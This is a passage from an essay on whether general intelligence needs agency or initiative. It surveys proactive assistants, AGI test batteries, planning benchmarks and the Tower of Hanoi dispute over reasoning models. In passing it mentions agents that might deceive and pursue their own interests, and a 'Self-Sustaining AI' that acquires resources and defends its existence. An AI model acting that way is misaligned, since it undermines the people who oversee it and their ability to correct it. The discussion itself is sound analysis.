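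Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives people information and leaves the actions to them, as a map application suggests a route. Gwern argued that agents would beat tools in two ways. They would be more useful, because people are slow and an agent doesn't have to wait for them. They would also be more intelligent, because an agent can choose its own data, computations and experiments, and can learn which choices pay off. Only the second claim bears on the Oracle. As an argument about answering questions, it becomes:

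1. To answer hard questions well, a system must choose what to look up, try or compute, and change course in light of the results.
2. Choosing actions and adjusting them to what happens is agency.
3. So a system that answers hard questions well has agency.

A simple calculation supports the first premise. Suppose a program has gone through 1,000 versions, and a fault introduced in one of them is present in every later version. Two systems try to find the first faulty version. Both reason perfectly about the evidence they have, but only one chooses its own tests. That system can start in the middle. If version 500 works, it tries version 750, and each result halves the range, so it needs at most ten tests. The other system receives test results in random order and has to wait until it has seen results for both the last good version and the first bad one, which takes about 667 results on average.

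Recognising when the evidence is insufficient also helps. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts. An assistant with that failing would not check a date in the museum's calendar, because it would already be confident of the answer.

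The second premise is more doubtful. A few lines of code can carry out the halving search, and they would continue unchanged if the test equipment broke and gave random results. This is agency only in a very thin sense. The code would not meet Miehling and colleagues' standard, which requires an agent to adapt when the relationship between its actions and their outcomes changes. A capable language model might meet it by noticing that the results contradict each other and checking the equipment. Chai and Railton would count even modest cases as agency, since they hold that "inquiry is a form of agency".

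Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, offered an alternative to Gwern's picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge and another check the design. Some services would develop new services, so the whole collection could become as general as any single agent. A service can search, plan and run tests while it works on its task, and it stops when the task ends. Even long-term planning can be a service, if the system delivers a plan and people decide whether to follow it.

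Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would aim to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. Given the 1,000 versions, such a system could tell a programmer that testing version 500 would be the most informative, and leave the programmer to run the test.

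Neither proposal refutes Gwern. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid agents because agents might imitate human deception and pursue their own interests. That is a reason to hope that non-agents can be just as capable, but it is not evidence that they can. Their system would also have far more possible theories than it could examine, so something in its design or training has to determine which ones it works on. Drexler can accept the argument as set out above, because his services may choose their own steps but have no goal that outlasts the task.

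Separating agency from initiative therefore resolves much of the disagreement. If Gwern is right, the oracle has to be some kind of agent while it works on a question. It would then no longer be an example of intelligence without agency, only of intelligence without initiative, since it works only when someone asks it something.

### Whether starting unprompted takes intelligence

Suppose, then, that the critics' real demand is for initiative. Engineers can satisfy it very cheaply, by having the harness call the model every morning with the overnight email and a standing instruction to report anything that needs attention. This suggests what might be called the trigger argument:

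1. A timer or a standing instruction can make an answering system start by itself.
2. Adding a timer does not make a system more intelligent.
3. So starting by itself is not part of what makes a system intelligent.

Chai and Railton credit a motion-sensitive light switch with very little agency, even though it responds without instructions from anyone. Human initiative also has triggers, such as an alarm, hunger or a colleague's remark that reminds someone of something, so acting "unprompted" is a matter of degree even for people.

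The argument works against the view that merely starting to act shows intelligence, but not against Conner's premise, which is about forming goals. The timer gives the assistant an occasion to act, but the assistant still has to find something worth doing.

That is much harder. Suppose the overnight email contains signs of 40 possible problems, one of which is the late catalogue. If the assistant reports all 40, the curator will soon stop reading its reports. A sensible rule is to raise a problem when

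p × L > c

where p is the probability that the problem is real, L is the loss that a warning would prevent and c is the cost of interrupting the curator. If there is a 50% chance that the catalogue will be late, and a warning would save $4,000, then the warning is worth $2,000 on average, and an interruption that costs $5 is well justified. A 1% chance of a misprint that would cost $100 to fix is worth only $1, and the assistant should leave it alone.

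The multiplication is trivial, but estimating p and L is hard because it takes knowledge of printers, exhibitions and what this curator cares about. Choosing worthwhile goals therefore requires intelligence, but largely the same intelligence an answering system would need if someone asked it how likely the catalogue was to be late and how much that would matter.

The assistant relies on the museum's standard for counting a late catalogue as a loss. A system that acquired its own purposes might rank the 40 problems quite differently. That would make it harder to use, but not obviously more intelligent.

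### Assistants that start by themselves

Chen and colleagues wrote that even agentic systems "typically act only when a user triggers a task". That was accurate in February 2026, but there were already exceptions. Five months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) that "now ChatGPT can start the conversation". Pulse, first offered as a preview to OpenAI's highest-paying subscribers, did research unprompted and prepared personal updates based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, presented Pulse as a step beyond ordinary agents, most of which "still need to be told what to do".

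In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI launched assistants that do more than give updates. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's assistants are called Dots. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each Dot has a web browser on a separate computer in the cloud and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the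 user connects.

Some of the uses that OpenAI advertises closely resemble the museum case. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot will notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and it would take a test of proactive problem-solving to find out how often a Dot misses the conflict or raises a false alarm. But it is no longer accurate to say of AI agents in general that "they act only when a user triggers a task".

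Conner's critics and defenders can both find some support in how Dots work. A Dot starts work without a request and may choose a specific aim the user had not thought of, such as a refund. Its broader purposes still come from the user, since OpenAI says that Dots "learn what matters to you". In Miehling and colleagues' terms, Dots have considerable autonomy in means and little in ends.

The companies also decide how much their agents can do unprompted. Southern (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, that Dots could review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this research was read-only. Keverenge adds that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot discovers that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match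 policy, but waits for the user's approval before requesting the refund. If OpenAI removed the approval step, the Dot would show more initiative without any change to the model.

At their launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. The same model can also run in an ordinary chat window, where it responds only when prompted. If a model had to act unprompted to be generally intelligent, GPT-6 Astra could meet the condition in one product and fail it in another. A defender of this condition could reply that general intelligence belongs to the whole system, so the Dot might have it and the chat window might not. That is consistent, but it means that adding a scheduler and a set of permissions can give a system general intelligence.

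Each Dot also no longer corresponds to a single model. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models, some of which use much less computing power than GPT-6 Astra. One model might spot the cheaper television and another might deal with the shop, but to the user it looks as if a single assistant remembered to check.

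## Two AGI test batteries modelled on human psychology

Psychologists were arguing about whether intelligence includes drive long before language models existed. David Wechsler, who created some of the most widely used IQ tests, defined intelligence in 1939 as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". He noticed that people with the same IQ could differ greatly in how well they coped with life. In papers from 1940 and 1943, he attributed part of the difference to what he called non-intellective factors, such as drive and persistence, and argued that a test that left them out could not measure the whole of intelligence.

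Wechsler's own tests nevertheless consist of tasks set by an examiner, such as defining a word, repeating digits, or copying a pattern with coloured blocks. Test-takers earn no points for starting something useful on their own. The reasons are partly practical. Psychologists can compare two people's scores only if both attempted the same tasks under the same instructions, and people who are free to choose what to do will choose different things. An hour-long session is also too short to show whether someone can keep a project going for months.

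There is also a reason of principle, which is that an IQ test is meant to show what people can do when they try. Examiners encourage them, hoping that a low score will reflect ability and not boredom. In 1949 the psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as IQ tests, from tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires. His distinction is close to the one between capability and propensity, and it makes initiative mostly a matter of personality. Motivation still affects IQ scores, since someone who gives up on the blocks after twenty seconds loses the points, but it is motivation to finish a task that somebody else chose.

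Two recent test batteries for AGI adapt the methods of human testing to machines, and both keep ability separate from drive.

### Planning as one per cent of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

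The battery has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Three depend heavily on what a system has already learned: general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing. Three concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other four are speed, visual processing, auditory processing and on-the-spot reasoning. Planning is part of on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 1% of the total.

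In one sample item, a traveller planning a 14-day trip wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights run only between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so they fit only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities. London has to come second because of the flights, and Bucharest last because of the meeting. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

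That is planning, but the item supplies the goal, all the constraints and a definite way to check the answer, which makes it what Herbert Simon called a well-structured problem. The system doesn't have to carry out the plan, so it never has to deal with a setback such as a cancelled flight. To earn the 1%, a system must solve at least 90% of the problems in the Natural Plan benchmark and at least 90% of a set of block-stacking problems.

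Adaptation, which counts for another 1%, comes closer to agency. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as matching their colours. The player is told only whether each choice was right, and the rule changes without warning. The player has to choose actions and adjust them to the results, although the goal is still fixed.

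| Part of the battery | Weight | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Adaptation | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rest of on-the-spot reasoning | 8% | 0% | 6% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The other eight abilities | 80% | 27% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 57% |

These totals are now out of date, but they show how little planning contributed to the score. GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points more than GPT-4, and planning accounted for one of those points. Planning is worth 1% of the total, so a system that could do everything else would score 99%.

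Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the broad abilities equally because they didn't want to assume which ones matter most in a machine. In humans, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, but they note that this need not hold for AI. They add that the abilities overlap, so a long mathematics problem may test some planning too. They recommend reporting all ten scores and warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% with a kind of amnesia that left it unable to store any long-term memories.

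A different way of averaging can penalise such gaps. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s_1 to s_n are the scores on the n abilities and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and GPT-4 a score of 7%.

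However, the exact figures depend on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%.

This method also barely lowers the score of a system that can't plan, because it applies to the ten broad abilities and planning is only a tenth of one of them. A system with zero for planning and full marks for everything else would have 90% for on-the-spot reasoning and 100% for the other nine abilities. Even its harmonic mean would be 98.9%.

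### Whether prompted performance is enough

A contract or law might one day take effect when somebody builds AGI, and a judge would then need a clear definition to apply. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) assesses definitions for this purpose. One criterion is whether a definition specifies that autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. Any of the three is acceptable, but a definition that omits the point fails the criterion, because a judge would not know whether to count what a system does only when prompted. Aguilera Briones criticises *A Definition of AGI* on this point, which leaves out autonomous agency without specifying whether prompted performance is sufficient.

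The criticism is fair, but the answer is easy to work out. A score of 100% signifies AGI, and a tester sets all the tasks, so a system that never started anything could get full marks. The one small exception is the test of long-term memory, which partly checks whether a system goes on applying a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". A system would lose marks if the user had to keep reminding it, but this is initiative only in following an earlier instruction.

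Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say some of the kinds of AI they list could arrive before AGI and others after it, so they evidently think a system could be an AGI without being able to sustain itself.

Gary Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors. A few months later, he and two colleagues objected to Chen and colleagues, arguing that AGI requires autonomous goal-directed behaviour. Marcus may not agree with every detail of the paper, but a system could pass its October 2025 test without meeting the definition he defended in 2026.

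### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) gives goal-directed behaviour a larger place. Its framework also has ten headings, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

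Executive functions are the abilities that organise thought and action around a goal. There are six, and preparing a museum exhibition would need all of them:

- **Goal setting and maintenance:** deciding that the catalogue must be ready for the opening, and keeping to that aim when other work comes in.
- **Planning:** working out when to send the files, check the proof and take delivery.
- **Inhibitory control:** holding back a habitual response, such as sending the files to last year's printer.
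- **Cognitive flexibility:** switching to another approach when the first one stops working.
- **Conflict resolution:** choosing between aims that compete, such as better paper and an earlier delivery.
- **Working memory:** keeping several dates and costs in mind while comparing them.

Goal setting is a notable inclusion because Shane Legg is a co-author, and the formula he devised with Hutter takes the goal as given. Prospective memory (remembering to do something when the time comes) and stimulus-driven attention (noticing a change that needs a response) are listed under other faculties but also bear on proactive problem-solving.

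The paper's short history of the term "AGI" supports Marcus better than Legg and Hutter's definition did. Legg suggested the term in 2001 as the title of a book, which described AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control". But the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any operation, and the definition Burnell and colleagues quote from him does not mention autonomy.

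They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot have trained it on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

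The result is a profile of ten percentages with no overall score, so a system with poor executive functions cannot make up for them with general knowledge. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly fails to match the generality of human intelligence.

That is too strict if lagging behind means scoring below the median person, because half of all people are below the median in any one faculty. If scores in every faculty followed a bell curve and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Someone who plans worse than most people still has general intelligence, and the same should apply to a machine.

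Burnell and colleagues say that propensities, such as a willingness to take risks, will strongly affect how safe and reliable a system is, but they exclude them from the profile and leave them for separate tests. This is the same division Cronbach made, and it means the profile leaves out initiative. An assistant could get an excellent score for executive functions if it planned an exhibition perfectly when asked, even if it never looked at the schedule otherwise.

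The two batteries also differ in what they test. Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, including their built-in tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions" that hide a lack of real memory. An assistant that kept its notes in a searchable file might have a good memory by the first standard but almost none by the second.

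### A separate scale for autonomy

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI* (2023), dealt with autonomy more directly. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, again including Legg, rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th.

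Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A tool automates small parts of a job that a person controls. A consultant does substantial work, but only when someone calls on it. An agent works with full autonomy. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one, just as the owner of a self-driving car may prefer to steer.

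This accounts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which responds only when prompted in a chat window but starts work by itself as a Dot. Its capability is much the same in both, but it is roughly a consultant in the first and closer to an agent in the second. Adding a scheduler therefore need not count as making it generally intelligent.

But the autonomy scale describes how people and a system share the work, not how well the system uses its freedom. Two assistants with permission to act alone would have the same level of autonomy, even if one spotted the late catalogue and the other sent the curator forty pointless warnings.

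### Tests of executive functions from a public competition

DeepMind's framework came without a finished set of tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science website Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps, including executive functions. Three of the entries for executive functions show how hard it is to test planning by itself. The models they tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

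*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry in which models had to assign employees to shifts. A conventional program calculated the best possible rota for comparison, and a perfect rota scored 100. The problems had between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill. The average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The best model's score, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8.

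The models could probably plan, but only for problems up to a certain size. However, writing out thousands of assignments without a mistake also takes accuracy and working memory, so weak planning may not explain the whole drop. The program that produced the perfect rotas has no general intelligence. A model that could run such a program would presumably do very well on the large problems, and its higher score would reflect the tool as much as its own planning.

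In *ExProf-Bench*, Duarte (2026) gave 33 models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use with brain-injured patients. In the planning test, a model had to find a route around a zoo that visited some places, avoided others and followed rules about the order. The average pass rate was 88%. The average was 51% on a test of flexibility, in which the model had to keep alternating between two sets of items. Most models either did very well on the flexibility test or failed badly. GPT-5.4 Nano passed 80% of the planning items and none of the flexibility items.

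Larger models did not always score higher. GPT-OSS-20B passed 95% of the flexibility items, while a version six times its size passed 40%. Some of the differences come from the scoring, though. DeepSeek-R1 got one of the lowest results partly because the scoring software misread the format of its reasoning. Duarte also counted an item as failed if the model made a mistake and then corrected it. Clinicians score patients this way, but the rule is odd for a test of goal-directed behaviour, because correcting mistakes is a large part of pursuing a goal.

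Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, used simple games that one of its creators describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the target changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake", but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

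Haiku had identified the problem and its cause but did not change course. Wechsler treated persistence as helping people act intelligently, but here it caused the failure. Like initiative, persistence seems to have an ideal range.

None of these three tests includes the human comparison that DeepMind's protocol calls for. The rota scores are relative to the best possible rota. Five people tried Turn Bench and found it easy, but five testers are not a representative sample. Nobody took the *ExProf-Bench* items, and Duarte instead refers to questionnaire norms from 1,637 adults.

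*AwarenessBench* (2026), which was not part of the competition, does compare models with people on the same battery. The best model outperformed all three groups of people on 9 of 13 cognitive functions, but models lagged behind people in metacognition and self-awareness. Scores were similar across the human groups but varied widely across models.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) also found evidence that planning in language models involves more than one ability, identifying two distinct abilities behind results on eight kinds of planning task. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help equally with both. If that is right, a single planning score can hide a serious weakness, whether planning counts for 1% of the total or is part of a larger faculty.

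*Triangulating LLM Progress* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of core executive functions correlated more with their results in interactive games than with their scores on standard question-and-answer benchmarks. This supports testing executive functions, because games, like most long projects, require responding to what has just happened.

### What planning puzzles measure in people

The best-known planning test for humans is the Tower of London. The person must rearrange three coloured balls on three pegs of different heights to match a picture, moving one ball at a time and using as few moves as possible. The version described in *Planning abilities of children* has 12 problems, and a solution earns three points on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third. *The role of cognitive flexibility on higher level executive functions* used 16 problems with older adults.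 Both studies also used Raven's matrices, a test of general reasoning in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern.

Using the two together makes sense because someone might do well on the Tower of London just by being good at reasoning. People who do well on tower puzzles tend to score higher on tests like Raven's, but the overlap is far from complete, and part of what reasoning doesn't explain may not be planning either. In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues gave 137 students a set of tests that included the Tower of Hanoi, a similar puzzle with discs. They identified three executive functions: inhibiting a response, shifting between tasks and updating working memory. These correlated with one another at between 0.42 and 0.63, so they were related but separate. Success on the Tower of Hanoi depended mainly on inhibition.

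This is probably because these puzzles contain tempting moves. Putting a disc straight onto its final peg looks like progress, but it can block the others, so a player who resists such moves does well even without looking far ahead. In a 2006 study of 234 young adults, Naomi Friedman, Miyake and colleagues found that intelligence was closely related to updating but not to inhibition or shifting. Tower puzzles therefore seem to measure something partly distinct from general reasoning, but it is misleading to call all of it planning.

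Planning scores from one puzzle also predict performance on other problems only modestly. *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* measured planning with Sokoban, a computer game in which the player pushes boxes into place in a warehouse. Scores correlated at 0.32 with how well students applied what they had learned in another problem-solving task, so the two shared about a tenth of their variation. The reported significance level implies a sample of roughly 100 students. Planning scores did not correlate significantly with how much the students learned about the other task.

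The link with everyday life is weaker still. Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich reviewed 20 studies in 2013 that compared tests of executive functions with questionnaires about everyday behaviour. Only 68 of the 286 correlations were statistically significant, and the median correlation was 0.19. Toplak and colleagues concluded that the tests measure how efficiently people think when an examiner has set the task, while the questionnaires measure how well people pursue goals when nobody has set them a task. The norms that Duarte used come from such a questionnaire, so they are not a sound baseline for models' scores on tests.

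A 1991 study by the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess is the clearest example of this gap. They examined three people with damage to the front of the brain, all of whom did well on intelligence tests. Two also did well on most of the standard tests for this kind of damage. Shallice and Burgess then gave them several simple tasks to divide their time between, and a list of errands to run in a shopping street. Each test took 15 to 30 minutes, and nobody told the patients when to switch tasks. All three had severe difficulty, typically spending too long on one task and neglecting the rest.

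*ExProf-Bench* includes a written version of the test with several tasks, and models passed 89% of its items on average. But the patients had difficulty carrying out the tasks, which a written answer doesn't require. A model can set out a timetable in a single reply without having to keep track of when to switch tasks while doing them.

Chen and colleagues could cite these patients as intelligent people who were bad at organising themselves. Wechsler could reply that their IQ scores left out part of their intelligence. Both would have to accept that good answers to set questions, even questions about planning, are weak evidence that a person can manage an afternoon of errands.

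## The Tower of Hanoi dispute over planning in reasoning models

The Tower of Hanoi, which Miyake and colleagues gave to students, has also become a test of whether language models can plan. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes. All the discs start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them to the third. The player can move only the top disc on a peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

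The largest disc cannot reach the third peg until the other n − 1 discs are all on the middle one. So the player has to move n − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs again to put them on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 doubles with every extra disc. One disc takes one move, so T(1) + 1 = 2 and T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575.

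A long solution can be easy to find. With an even number of discs, a player can move the smallest disc one peg to the right (returning to the first peg after the third), then make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc, and keep alternating. With an odd number, the smallest disc goes left instead. Someone who knows this rule can solve the puzzle without thinking ahead, but could still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

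### Apple's experiments

In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported tests of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These models did well on mathematics exams, but they might have seen similar questions in training. The team therefore used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

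- **Tower of Hanoi**, with up to 12 discs in the revised version of the paper.
- **Checkers Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers on a line, with one empty space between them, swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
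- **Blocks World:** the player rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and none could use tools. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. A program checked each move. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but it failed if any move was wrong.

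On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of the same models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored close to zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and typically went wrong around the fourth.

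Two further results surprised the team. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also hardly changed when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks. Gary Marcus discussed the results in the Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, cited the results as further evidence that reasoning models cannot reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

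### Which replies hold

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came out the same month. Lawsen credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper makes three main objections, some stronger than others.

He was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Apple had set such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised paper, but pointed out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable, so the mistake does not account for the whole result.

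Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes more moves but is easier, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other 99 over one at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, and the player has to find one of very few sequences that work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

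Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. He estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token answer can fit the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs but not the 8,191 needed for 13. This was a good reason to leave out the largest puzzles, as Apple's revised paper does. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit.

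He suggests that the models stopped early by choice. In someone else's rerun, one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That would reflect propensity, not capability, and a tester could address it by telling the model to write out every move. However, the models Apple tested typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight discs, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Stopping to save space might explain an unfinished list, but not a wrong move near the beginning.

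Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested this explanation by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed from about eight discs upward. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting closer to a solution.

One of Lawsen's objections is that the models could write a program to solve the puzzle. He asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, just as a teacher might ask students to solve an integral by hand even though software could do it.

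Both sides have a point. The programs show that the models knew a method, but not that they had worked it out, because many textbooks contain it. Knowing a method is also different from following it for a thousand moves. Apple's own results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in following the method, since a model that only lacked a plan would have done better when given one. This evidence would be stronger if the supplied method had been easier to follow. For the Tower of Hanoi, Apple supplied a recursive procedure, which repeatedly calls itself on smaller stacks, so the model had to keep track of many unfinished subtasks. The rule about the smallest disc avoids this.

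### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is p^n (n now counts steps, not discs). To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

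| Accuracy per move | Length for 50% success | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 moves | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 moves | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 moves | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the 50% length about ten times longer. The formula also shows how a constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve most eight-disc puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disc puzzles, even though its accuracy per move would be the same in both.

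But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results well. With ten discs, Claude seems to have made a mistake within 100 moves half the time. The same error rate would cause failures in about a fifth of the five-disc puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, though it could get through more than 100 moves with ten. So its accuracy per move seems to have been lower on larger puzzles, even near the start.

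The errors were not just unlucky random choices either. Language models normally pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the model failed completely at eight discs, though it had solved 18% of those puzzles with the randomness on.

### Measuring execution separately

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguished planning from execution, or carrying out a plan's steps. They argued that critics had mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning, and designed a task that required no planning.

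They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, got all of the first 15 turns right less than half the time.

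Their accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the more the models made at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. The experiment tested only the effect of mistakes in earlier turns, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning model's early mistakes cause later ones within a single long answer, such as a list of Tower of Hanoi moves.

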